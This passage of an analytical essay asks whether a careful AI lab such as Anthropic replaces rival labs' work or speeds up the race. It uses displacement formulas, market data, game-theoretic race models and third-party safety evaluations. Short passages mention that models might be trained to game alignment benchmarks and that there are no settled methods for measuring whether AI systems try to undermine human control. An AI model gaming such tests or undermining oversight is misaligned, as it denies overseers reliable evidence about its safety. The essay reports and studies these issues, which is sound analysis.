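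3. What the careful lab takes, its rivals have to do without, so they do less.
4. The careful lab does the work more safely than they would have.

By definition, only one lab can be first. The rest of the argument is empirical, and a failure at any step can break it.

Amodei states the first step without qualification in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He calls the technology's progress "inexorable" and writes, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started by a critic of Anthropic, a commenter answered "Nope" to the claim that AGI is coming whether people like it or not. The commenter suggested that the labs are free to build it only because most people don't know what many LessWrong users know.

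That dispute is about whether anybody can stop AI. The displacement argument needs only the narrower claim that one lab can't stop it by staying out, which could be true even if governments could stop it tomorrow. But the argument also depends on when rivals would have done the same work. If they would have done it on the same schedule, the careful lab's work replaced theirs one for one. If they would have done it five years later, much of the careful lab's work was extra, and the argument has much less support, even though powerful AI was "coming regardless."

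Some of the resources are much more limited than others. Chips are the clearest case. Manufacturers can't increase output much in a few months, so when one lab buys a chip, another lab can't have it. Over several years, though, large orders encourage them to build more factories. Customers are harder to judge. A company that switches from ChatGPT to Claude takes revenue away from OpenAI, but a company that pays for both doesn't, and neither does one that had never bought AI before.

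Well-known founders may face almost no limit on capital. One of Anthropic's early investors, commenting in *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and thought that in most alternative worlds venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start. This is a reasonable defence of the investment, since the company would have existed anyway. But it counts against the displacement argument, because if such founders can always find money, Anthropic's fundraising leaves its rivals with about as much as they had before.

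Few people know how to train frontier models, so hiring them away from a rival could slow that rival down. But some of the staff a careful lab attracts would never have worked for a careless one. Samin urges people not to work on making AI more capable at Anthropic, and objects much less to alignment work there. If a researcher who ignored this advice would have turned down the same job at OpenAI, then Anthropic has added a researcher to the race without taking one from OpenAI. Another commenter on Amodei's essay made the related complaint that Anthropic is the most effective company at getting people who worry about extinction to accept the financial incentives for rapid progress.

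The third step can fail even when the resources are scarce. A rival that loses customers might cut its research budget, but it might also raise more money and release its next model sooner to win them back. Only evidence about how rivals have behaved can show which response is more common.

Careful labs talk about the fourth step most. In the discussion under *Anthropic Announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, one commenter argued that if alignment is very hard, Anthropic's AI is just as likely to kill everyone as any other lab's. The commenter added that safety-conscious leaders are almost always forced into the same decisions as everyone else to stay in front. Elmore goes further in *Anthropic delenda est*, arguing that Anthropic does the same harm as every other company trying to build superintelligence, and does further harm by persuading people that superintelligence can be built safely.

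The benefit of this step also depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, which Anthropic's 2023 statement treats as anywhere from very easy to impossible. If it is very easy, a careless lab will probably manage it too, and a careful lab prevents few catastrophes by taking its place. If it is impossible, no amount of care is enough. The safety gap, the difference in risk between the careful lab doing a piece of work and a rival doing it, can be large only between these extremes. In the most pessimistic scenarios, winning business from less careful developers would be of little use, and Anthropic wrote that its role would be to provide evidence of the danger and warn the world so that it could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

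### A share of today's work, or the first decisive system

People who say a careful lab should displace careless ones may be thinking about the present or the end of the race. In the market-share version, the careful lab takes over some of the training, selling and deployment that AI companies are doing now. In the first-builder version, somebody will eventually build a decisive system, an AI so capable that whoever controls it can largely determine what happens next, and the careful lab should build it first.

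Either version could be right without the other. A lab might take business from careless rivals for years and never have a real chance of building the decisive system. Or it might build that system first, after a race in which all its rivals spent far more than they otherwise would have. So evidence that Anthropic has won customers from OpenAI bears directly on the market-share version, but only indirectly on who will be first.

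The first-builder version is also much older than Anthropic's constitution, and other labs' defenders use it. In his Astral Codex Ten essay on OpenAI's 2023 plans, Scott Alexander described a "Race Argument" as a guess at how people there might be thinking. On this argument, "the good people", usually whoever is making the argument, have a lead of perhaps two years over "the bad people", usually some combination of Mark Zuckerberg and China, and can choose when to use it up by slowing down. Slowing down now would give alignment researchers two more years to study how to stop language models from saying bad words, while waiting until just before AI becomes dangerous would give them two more years to study how to stop it from inventing superweapons. The good people should therefore save their lead and keep going at full speed.

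This argument combines displacement with the late-time weight w. If a late year is worth five present ones, a two-year lead is worth ten present years if saved and two if used immediately, so saving it looks better as long as the chance of keeping it is above one in five. This comparison leaves out the downsides of going at full speed in the meantime, which include making rivals move faster.

Alexander doubted that anyone could keep such a lead. DeepMind thought it was establishing one, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought it had one, but within a few months of its GPT release, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models. After OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E, little-known startups produced their own within months. Alexander concluded that this work had "just moved everyone forward together". Anthropic is on his list of companies that caught up with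 OpenAI, so anyone who accepted the Race Argument for OpenAI would have to see Anthropic's founding as a setback, though Anthropic's defenders can use the same argument to justify it.

### How much displacement is enough

The market-share version comes down to a short calculation. Suppose each unit of activity at the careful lab does an amount of harm c, and each unit at its rivals does an amount k. The displacement rate d is the number of units of rival activity that disappear for each unit the careful lab adds. It is negative if rivals respond by doing more. Then:

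Change in harm per unit the careful lab adds = c − d × k

Suppose each unit of the careful lab's work adds risk c, each unit of its rivals' work adds risk k, and each unit of the careful lab's work displaces d units of theirs. The careful lab then lowers total risk only if d is greater than c/k. For example, if its work adds half as much risk per unit as its rivals' work, each unit has to displace more than half a unit of theirs.

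In the discussion under Amodei's essay, someone asked people to rate the leading AI companies by their influence on the future per dollar spent, on a scale where the worst lab scores −100. One commenter's median guess was that if an average company scores −100, Anthropic scores −75. The commenter thought that most of these companies care about safety roughly 10 percent as much as they should, and that Anthropic cares roughly 15 percent as much as it should. The commenter didn't propose the formula, but reading the scores as k = 100 and c = 75 gives a threshold of 0.75.

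| Displacement rate d | Harm the careful lab does | Rival harm that disappears | Net change in harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75 | 100 | −25 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 50 | +25 |
| −0.2 | 75 | −20 | +95 |

The commenter may well have meant something different by −75. The question was about a lab's whole influence, and the commenter said that Anthropic makes things worse overall by pushing more competition. If the score already includes how rivals respond, Anthropic does 75 units of harm per dollar, and subtracting displaced activity would count that response twice. The commenter also saw a significant chance, though below 50 percent, that Anthropic is the worst company in its actual effects, because its safety work might create a false sense of security and so prevent good regulation. Another respondent, whose uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude, gave every lab a negative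 score and thought Anthropic did more damage than OpenAI. So the table illustrates how the formula works and should not be read as an estimate.

A lab can fail this test while being safer than every rival, because some of its work is new and adds harm that no rival would have done. At d = 0.5, half of each unit of the lab's work replaces work that a rival would have done. That half does 37.5 units of harm instead of the rival's 50, reducing harm by 12.5. The other half replaces nothing and adds 37.5, so total harm rises by 25.

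Total harm can therefore rise even as the industry's average harm per dollar falls. Suppose rivals spend $100 billion and do 100 units of harm per billion, or 10,000 units. A careful lab then enters and spends $20 billion at 75 units per billion. If d is 0.5, the rivals' spending falls to $90 billion, and total harm rises 5 percent to 10,500 units, with 9,000 from the rivals and 1,500 from the new lab. Average harm per billion still falls from 100 to about 95, and anyone comparing the companies would rank the newcomer first.

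A 2026 exchange in *Ryan Baylon's Quick takes* illustrates this difference. Baylon asked whether Anthropic had ever produced anything that slowed AI progress more than the company had advanced it. A commenter replied by pointing to expensive things Anthropic had done to show that it cares about safety. The commenter granted that people could reasonably think the company does net harm by racing, but thought it also reasonable to admire what it had done, especially compared with others. Both judgements can be correct, because the admiration concerns c/k and the worry about racing concerns d.

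Baylon's question is slightly too strict as a test of displacement. A lab that slows its rivals by more than it adds has a d above 1, but a lab that is safer than the rivals it replaces can lower risk with a d somewhat below 1, even though it speeds up AI a little. With the guessed numbers, anything above 0.75 is enough. If the lab is only slightly safer than its rivals, d must still be close to 1. If its rivals don't slow down, or respond by doing more, d is zero or negative, and the lab adds to the risk however careful it is, as long as its own work does any harm.

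The formula also depends on which rival loses the work, because k is the harm done by the activity that disappears, and this may be quite different from the industry average. If a company chooses Claude because it wants a cautious supplier, its second choice may have been the next most cautious lab, and the most reckless developer may lose no work. If the next most cautious lab does 80 units of harm per dollar, the threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.94.

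Founding a lab and running an established one may have very different displacement rates. The person who asked for the ratings worried that they might be biased against small labs, because even a lab that spends very little adds one to the number of labs, and the harm from that is roughly fixed. Suppose founding a lab does 1,000 units of harm because rivals hurry when they see a new competitor. If d is 0.8 from then on, each further billion dollars the lab spends reduces total harm by 5 units, so it has to spend $200 billion to offset the harm of its founding. Someone could therefore believe that Anthropic should not have been founded and still oppose closing it now.

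### The sum for being first

The first-builder version doesn't require rivals to do any less today, so the formula with d doesn't apply to it. It depends on how the careful lab changes each lab's chance of being first, and on how likely a catastrophe is if that lab wins:

Change in risk = the sum, over all labs, of (change in that lab's chance of being first) × (risk of catastrophe if that lab is first)

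Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 20 percent if the careful lab builds the first decisive system and 30 percent if any rival does. If the careful lab expands and raises its chance of being first from 10 to 30 percent, the overall risk falls from 29 to 27 percent. Tripling the lab's chance reduces the risk by only 2 percentage points because a rival would still be first 70 percent of the time, and the risk would be 20 percent even if the careful lab were first.

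The formula holds the risk of each victory fixed, but the careful lab's expansion may also bring the decisive system closer and make everyone rush. If that adds 3 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk becomes 30 percent, and the lab has made things worse. A participant in the Samin thread asked what good it does if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone a bit earlier than OpenAI would have. If the two labs' systems are equally dangerous, changing which lab wins does not reduce the risk, and building the system earlier only does harm.

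The reduction in risk also depends on which competitor's chance of winning falls. Suppose the risk would be 20 percent if the careful lab won, 25 percent if a fairly cautious competitor won, and 40 percent if a reckless one won. Shifting 20 percentage points of the chance of winning from the fairly cautious competitor to the careful lab lowers the overall risk by 1 point, while shifting them from the reckless one lowers it by 4.

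Finally, the careful lab's 20 percent has to include risks that arise after it wins. If its own system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a reckless lab finishes a few months later and adds a further 10 percent chance in the worlds that survive, the total is 28 percent. That is only 2 percentage points lower than the 30 percent risk if a rival wins. For winning to reduce the risk much more, the first builder needs to be able to stop the others, protect people from their systems, or persuade them to stop.

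OpenAI's charter, which Alexander quotes, makes a promise of that last kind. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If a rival kept such a promise, the first-builder version would be much stronger, because a careful lab close to winning would gain help and lose a competitor. Alexander called the clause a great start, but asked who would decide whether a project had a better-than-even chance, what counted as AGI, and which projects were safety-conscious enough to help.

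## Does an additional frontier lab replace its rivals or add to the race?

The case for displacement requires a careful lab's work to mostly replace its rivals' work. The displacement rate d, the amount of rival activity that disappears for each unit the careful lab adds, has to be fairly close to 1 unless the lab is far safer than its rivals. Nobody has measured d, but every frontier lab needs customers, money, chips and researchers, and there is some evidence for each about whether Anthropic took its share from other labs or increased the total.

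### Customers, money, chips and researchers

Anthropic has taken market share from OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that OpenAI's share of business use of language models fell from 50 percent at the end of 2023 to 25 percent by mid-2025, while Anthropic's reached 32 percent. But annual business spending on model access had recently risen from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion. Half of $3.5 billion is $1.75 billion and a quarter of $8.4 billion is $2.1 billion, so OpenAI probably earned more from these customers after losing half its share.

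Both companies also grew in 2026. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites Financial Times figures showing that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. OpenAI's had risen 35 percent since the start of the third quarter, to over $40 billion. If Anthropic had grown only by taking OpenAI's customers, OpenAI's revenue should have fallen.

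That autumn looks more like displacement. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Fortune summarised in December. But two flat months don't show that Anthropic was the cause. The companies also count sales differently. Axios reported in October that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Comparing Anthropic's $65 billion with OpenAI's lower figures therefore exaggerates the difference.

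The supply of investment seems even less fixed. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest share offering ever. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so the sale raised enough to cover more than seven such quarters. The displacement was enormous if that money would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, but a public share sale can draw on money from almost anywhere, including savings that would have gone into banks or government bonds. *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？* (李, 2026) reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's main corporate backer, also put billions into Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic's success may even help its rivals raise money by showing investors how much an AI company can earn.

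Displacement is most plausible for chips, at least until manufacturers can build more factories. But the lab left with fewer chips may be Google rather than OpenAI. Anthropic does much of its work on chips designed by Google and Amazon, and without Anthropic, Google might have used more of its own chips to train Gemini.

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and several had worked on GPT-3. Few people in 2021 had that experience, so OpenAI lost expertise it couldn't quickly replace. But hiring later recruits like Joe Carlsmith takes little away from Anthropic's competitors. He came from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, to help design Claude's character. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) acknowledges the worry that Anthropic already takes too much of the AI safety community's talent.

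The ranges below are rough judgements based on this evidence, and someone else could reasonably choose quite different ones.

| Input | Displacement within a year | Displacement over several years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Investment | 0 to 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Chips | 0.7 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Experienced researchers | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

The overall displacement rate depends mostly on the scarcest input, so the rows shouldn't be averaged. If every lab has plenty of money but can't get enough chips, extra investment mostly raises the price of chips, and the overall rate is close to the rate for chips. A careful lab that enters during a shortage may therefore replace its rivals almost one for one for a year or two, but once manufacturers have expanded, much of its work is additional. If we guess that Anthropic does three quarters as much harm per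 dollar as an average lab, d has to exceed 0.75 for its spending to reduce total harm. Chips and experienced researchers might meet that standard in the short run, but no input in the table meets it over several years.

### Why market figures can't settle it

Two companies can grow together even if one is displacing the other. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had annualised revenue of $65 billion and OpenAI about $40 billion. If OpenAI would have had $105 billion without Anthropic, each dollar Anthropic earned cost OpenAI a dollar, and d for revenue was 1. If OpenAI would have had $72.5 billion, d was 0.5. If it would still have had $40 billion, d was zero. If it would have had only $35 billion, because competition with Anthropic pushed it to make better products, d was slightly negative. The published figures are consistent with all four cases.

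A fall in OpenAI's revenue wouldn't settle the question either, because a weak product or a price cut could have caused it. And revenue is only a rough guide to dangerous activity, because a company that loses customers won't necessarily spend less on training.

A better test would be an event that suddenly made one lab stronger or weaker for reasons unrelated to customer demand. People who argue about displacement tend to rely on a few events that loosely resemble this.

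### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose not to release it. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic made sacrifices in the past to avoid pushing the frontier and that its stated reluctance was genuine, though it did not last. If one lab's restraint slows the others, the effect should have appeared after Anthropic held Claude back.

OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT after rumours spread inside the company that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023. According to three people who were at OpenAI, its leaders told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks, using an existing model. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4, which it released the following March.

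This is the clearest documented case of Anthropic's existence making a rival move faster. If the account is right, d was negative for a while even though Anthropic had released nothing. Anthropic had given up the first big group of chatbot users without slowing the race.

The effect of the hurry is harder to estimate. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4, the rumours brought its chatbot forward by about three and a half months. Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of how much closer the whole release brought AGI range from one to 16 weeks. These are upper limits on the rumours' effect, because OpenAI would probably have released a chatbot before long anyway. The evidence of the rumours' influence is also a few people's memories of why their leaders acted, and OpenAI had other reasons to want a popular product.

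### Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, whose largest version matched or beat the best public models on many tests. Some people in the safety community felt that Anthropic had abandoned an understanding that it wouldn't push the frontier. Carlsmith finds some evidence that early investors had the impression it wouldn't. He says that breaking a promise would be bad, but that this is different from benefiting from a reluctance that was sincere but didn't last.

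Critics said the release of Claude 3 was bad for "race dynamics", which could mean that OpenAI would release its next model sooner, test it less, or move researchers and chips away from safety work. A defender of the release argued that OpenAI could launch three months early by cutting testing, but not by cutting much from training, because the new model had to beat Claude 3. But the defender thought an earlier launch unlikely, because OpenAI had gone a year without replacing GPT-4, Google had already announced a comparable model, and Claude 3 was only slightly ahead. The defender also argued that safety researchers couldn't easily switch to making models more capable, because that work needs different skills.

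OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks after Anthropic released Claude 3. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported complaints from inside OpenAI that it had squeezed safety testing into about a week to meet the launch date. That is roughly the harm critics had feared, but Anthropic may have had little to do with it. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that OpenAI was thinking at least as much about Google. Meta was also a strong competitor, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much Claude 3 added to the pressure to hurry.

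The defender also pointed out that some of Anthropic's new revenue would come out of OpenAI's profits. This is displacement through market share, and Menlo's figures suggest it happened to some extent. But in a market growing that quickly, OpenAI could lose share and still have more money to spend on its next model.

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

The nearest thing to an experiment came in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to disable its two most powerful models three days after launch because of a disputed "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The order covered any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States" (The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*). To comply, Anthropic disabled the models for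 every customer on June 12. On June 30 it announced that the government had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The episode is useful evidence because its cause lay outside the market. If customers had moved to OpenAI during those weeks and back in July, that would be good evidence that the labs' products replace each other. The available reports mostly describe movement towards Chinese models. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) describes an opening for Chinese rivals because customers had begun to doubt the reliability of American AI. 李 reports that shares linked to Chinese developers of open models rose sharply on the following Monday. Businesses can run open models on their own machines, so a government order to Anthropic cannot switch them off. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and MiniMax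 had some of the most used models that month on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' systems.

None of this shows that the withdrawal caused customers to switch. Only a few days of the month covered by the OpenRouter ranking came after the shutdown. The head of one AI company told the same reporter that he had heard more interest in open models in the previous month than in the whole previous year, but most of that month came before the order. Rising prices were already pushing businesses towards cheaper models.

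There are also three reasons to expect the episode to reveal little about displacement:

- Customers had been using the withdrawn models for only three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. For most users the obvious replacement for Claude Fable 5 was an older Claude. Even in July, after Fable returned, Ramp's data on business spending put it at 8 percent and the older Opus 4.8 at 28 percent, as Willison reports.
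- The government held up OpenAI's next model as well. Techzine's *Fable 5 promotion extended, GPT-5.6 on the way* describes GPT-5.6 as close to wide release in July after a similar block. OpenAI therefore couldn't respond with its best product.
- Nineteen days is too short for a lab to plan, fund and train a different model.

Anthropic's total revenue grew by 38 percent between May and July despite the interruption. OpenAI then gained ground, according to Ramp's data from more than 70,000 American companies (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*). Lingering worries about the shutdown, Fable's high price and the arrival of GPT-5.6 may each have contributed.

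MiniMax presented its newest release as a kind of answer to Washington, arguing that a few companies shouldn't control advanced AI or be able to withdraw it. That changed how it advertised a model, but none of these reports describes a rival that trained a larger model or launched one sooner because Anthropic's were unavailable. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the level of capability that worried the government. If that is right, withdrawing Anthropic's models removed little of the danger, at least of that kind.

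### Racing to the precipice

Because the episodes leave so much open, people often turn to theory. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

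A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds another team winning. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who builds safe AI, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε, which costs it ε/n. It has no reason to change its safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

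s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, it is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero for two teams, 33 percent for three and 60 percent for five.

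Additional teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a 3 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The risk also depends on what the teams know about capabilities. With two teams and μ = e = 1, it rises from 50 to 67 percent if both teams know both teams' capabilities, because close competitors can see how close they are. A lab that releases a strong model gives its rivals some information about how they compare.

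The model is often cited against founding another lab, but it leaves out the main thing that Anthropic's defenders care about, which is that some developers may be more careful than others. In the model, all teams are equally hostile, draw their capabilities from the same range and choose the same safety rule, and none is careful on principle. Adding a team that fixes its safety level in advance and keeps to it is fairly easy. The table gives the results when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and μ = e = 1. An "ordinary" team chooses whatever safety level serves it best.

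| Teams | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Two ordinary teams | 50% |
| Two ordinary teams plus a third ordinary team | 67% |
| Two ordinary teams plus a careful team (s = 0.75) | 52% |
| Two ordinary teams plus a completely safe team (s = 1) | 50% |
| One ordinary team and a careful team (s = 0.75) | 31% |
| One ordinary team and a completely safe team (s = 1) | 12% |

In this model, a careful team that joins the race adds far less risk than another ordinary team would, but it doesn't noticeably reduce the risk either. Even a completely safe newcomer barely changes the risk, because its precautions make it so slow that it wins only 4 percent of the time, and the other teams cut their safety slightly in response. A careful team greatly reduces the risk when it takes an ordinary team's place, so almost all of its value comes from replacing that team.

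These numbers shouldn't be applied to real labs. The model leaves out calendar time, so it can't include the harm of dangerous AI arriving sooner. It also assumes that each team chooses its level of safety only once and that only the first AI matters.

### Newer models with different kinds of labs

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. This is a problem for the displacement argument, because a new lab can make every lab less careful even if all its chips and money come from rivals and the industry gets no bigger.

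According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), their model also implies that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down as well. A publicly funded project that put safety first could have a similar effect. But a lab that depends on selling the best AI model may struggle to make such a commitment believable.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies how rivals respond to an additional lab. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. In the illustrative scenario, two racing labs each devote 11 percent of their computing power to capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three labs, each devotes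 50 percent and the chance is 75 percent. With four, each devotes 95 percent and the chance is 81 percent.

If one of the three labs nearly stops, the other two reduce their share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction in risk is 27 percent of what it would be if all three followed the same rule. If the restrained lab instead spends 10 percent, its rivals reduce their share only to 46 percent, and the risk is 68 percent.

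These results describe an existing racer that becomes careful. If a careful lab instead joins two racers, the risk rises from 53 percent, the two-lab risk, to 57 percent if the newcomer does almost no capability research, and to 68 percent if it spends 10 percent on it. Gan doesn't make this comparison. Part of the increase comes from the assumption that a fixed industry-wide danger is divided among the labs, so each racer takes account of only a third of the danger its speed adds, instead of half. But as in the extended version of the older model, a careful lab reduces the risk when it replaces a racer and not when it joins the existing ones.

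Rivals may also respond to small amounts of restraint by speeding up. In Gan's model, they slow down only if the prize for winning is large compared with what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. The prize must be more than three times that amount with three labs, and more than fifteen times with five. Other labs are therefore less likely to follow a careful lab's example in a crowded market.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Both race if the risk of disaster is low, but if it is high enough, they can restrain each other without government involvement. In that cautious arrangement, only the leader or a tied pair pauses, and a firm that is behind always races to catch up. So a careful lab that starts behind would have to go at full speed for a while before its restraint could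 influence anyone.

People seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' position in the race affected whether they chose unsafe development, while their general willingness to take risks did not significantly predict it. If companies behave like the participants, a careful lab that takes the lead may make its rivals more reckless. But Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms sometimes delay to learn from a competitor's experience, so a lab that deploys early might instead lead others to wait.

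### When a lab's work speeds up others

A careful lab can also help its rivals accomplish more, because they learn from its discoveries. Suppose each unit of the lab's activity displaces 0.6 units of rival activity, but its discoveries help rivals as much as 0.2 extra units of their own activity would. The effective displacement rate is then 0.4.

Some of a lab's knowledge reaches competitors even if the lab publishes nothing. Competitors can see from a released model that a new ability is possible, and an experienced researcher can often guess how the developers trained it. Staff who leave, including safety researchers, take knowledge with them. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* describes how Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in 2019 and circulated a memo in favour of scaling up language models. GPT-3 later led DeepMind to put more resources into the idea.

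Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, is a more direct route. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from building competing models this way, but distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in July talks as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

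If the American official is right, every improvement to Claude may soon help developers whom Anthropic considers less careful. But without Claude, those developers could still have distilled OpenAI's and Google's models, so the harm Anthropic adds is only the extra progress they make by having Claude as well. That extra progress could be large on tasks where Claude is clearly the best model and close to nothing on others.

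Sharing can even reduce racing. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But real leaks come late, so the leader still gets a head start, and they reach foreign rivals, who aren't in the model. A leading lab that expects others to copy its work within months might slow down, or it might speed up to keep its lead.

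### Imagining a world without Anthropic

Shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith tried to judge its overall effect by imagining the AI landscape with and without it. He felt worse about the one without it. He thought the company was good for the world in expectation, though he was less sure than he would have liked.

Carlsmith's reasons have little to do with displacement. He thinks that frontier labs can do some important things unusually well, such as studying alarming behaviour in the latest models and supporting good regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He counts Anthropic's contribution to racing and shorter timelines as a downside, but thinks these benefits outweigh it. Someone could agree with all this and still believe that d is zero or negative.

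He cautions in a footnote that the thought experiment requires imagining what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead. Simply deleting the company from today's world, so that OpenAI and Google carry on without a cautious competitor, leaves out the work those people would have done elsewhere. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, it might have become both more capable and more careful. Anthropic would then have displaced some of OpenAI's work while making the rest of it more dangerous. If many of the staff would have worked for governments or independent safety groups, their work on Claude's capabilities is nearly all additional, and the world has also lost the work they would have done there.

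Critics who run the same thought experiment reach the opposite conclusion. One credits Anthropic with a little progress on technical safety but blames it for substantially accelerating the race, and thinks the world would probably be safer with less of both. Greg Colbourn commented that Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Carlsmith had said that the technology had at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic might play an important part in doing so.

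The two sides disagree partly about how valuable Anthropic's safety work is, which no estimate of d could settle. They also seem to compare the company with different alternatives. The critic thinks Anthropic could have stayed in business with models somewhat behind the best, so a world without Anthropic isn't the only alternative to consider. Such a lab might still have won cautious customers and studied fairly advanced models, while giving its rivals less to copy and less reason to hurry.

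## How much safer the careful lab is, and whether competition erodes the difference

Even if a lab replaced its rivals' work one for one, it would reduce risk only to the extent that it did the work more safely than they would have. This difference is the safety gap. Anthropic is widely seen as one of the more careful labs, but a lab can be more careful than its rivals and still be almost as likely to cause a catastrophe.

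### Comparing the same work at two labs

A fair comparison would take two labs whose models are equally capable, serve similar customers and have similar freedom inside the company. For each lab, we would want to know how likely its model is to attempt something catastrophic or help a person who does, how likely the lab is to notice, and how likely it is to stop the harm in time. The models have to be equally capable because a lab with weak models may be safe only because they can't do much, and the most careful lab may pose the greatest risk if it has the most capable model.

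Published policies are much easier to compare, but grades based on them may not track risk. In February 2026 Anthropic started promising regular public reports on the risks of its models and stopped promising to pause if it couldn't keep those risks acceptable. The change didn't immediately make its models any safer or more dangerous, but a rating based on disclosure would have gone up and one based on binding commitments would have gone down.

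Tests of how models behave are more relevant, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, studied the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Because one evaluator studied all four companies, the report is much closer to a fair comparison than the companies' accounts of themselves. But it covers only part of the safety gap, because customers can also misuse a model.

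Secrecy makes the safety gap harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable motive for a lab that hopes to displace its rivals, since leaked methods would help them. But the public has to rely on METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

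### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

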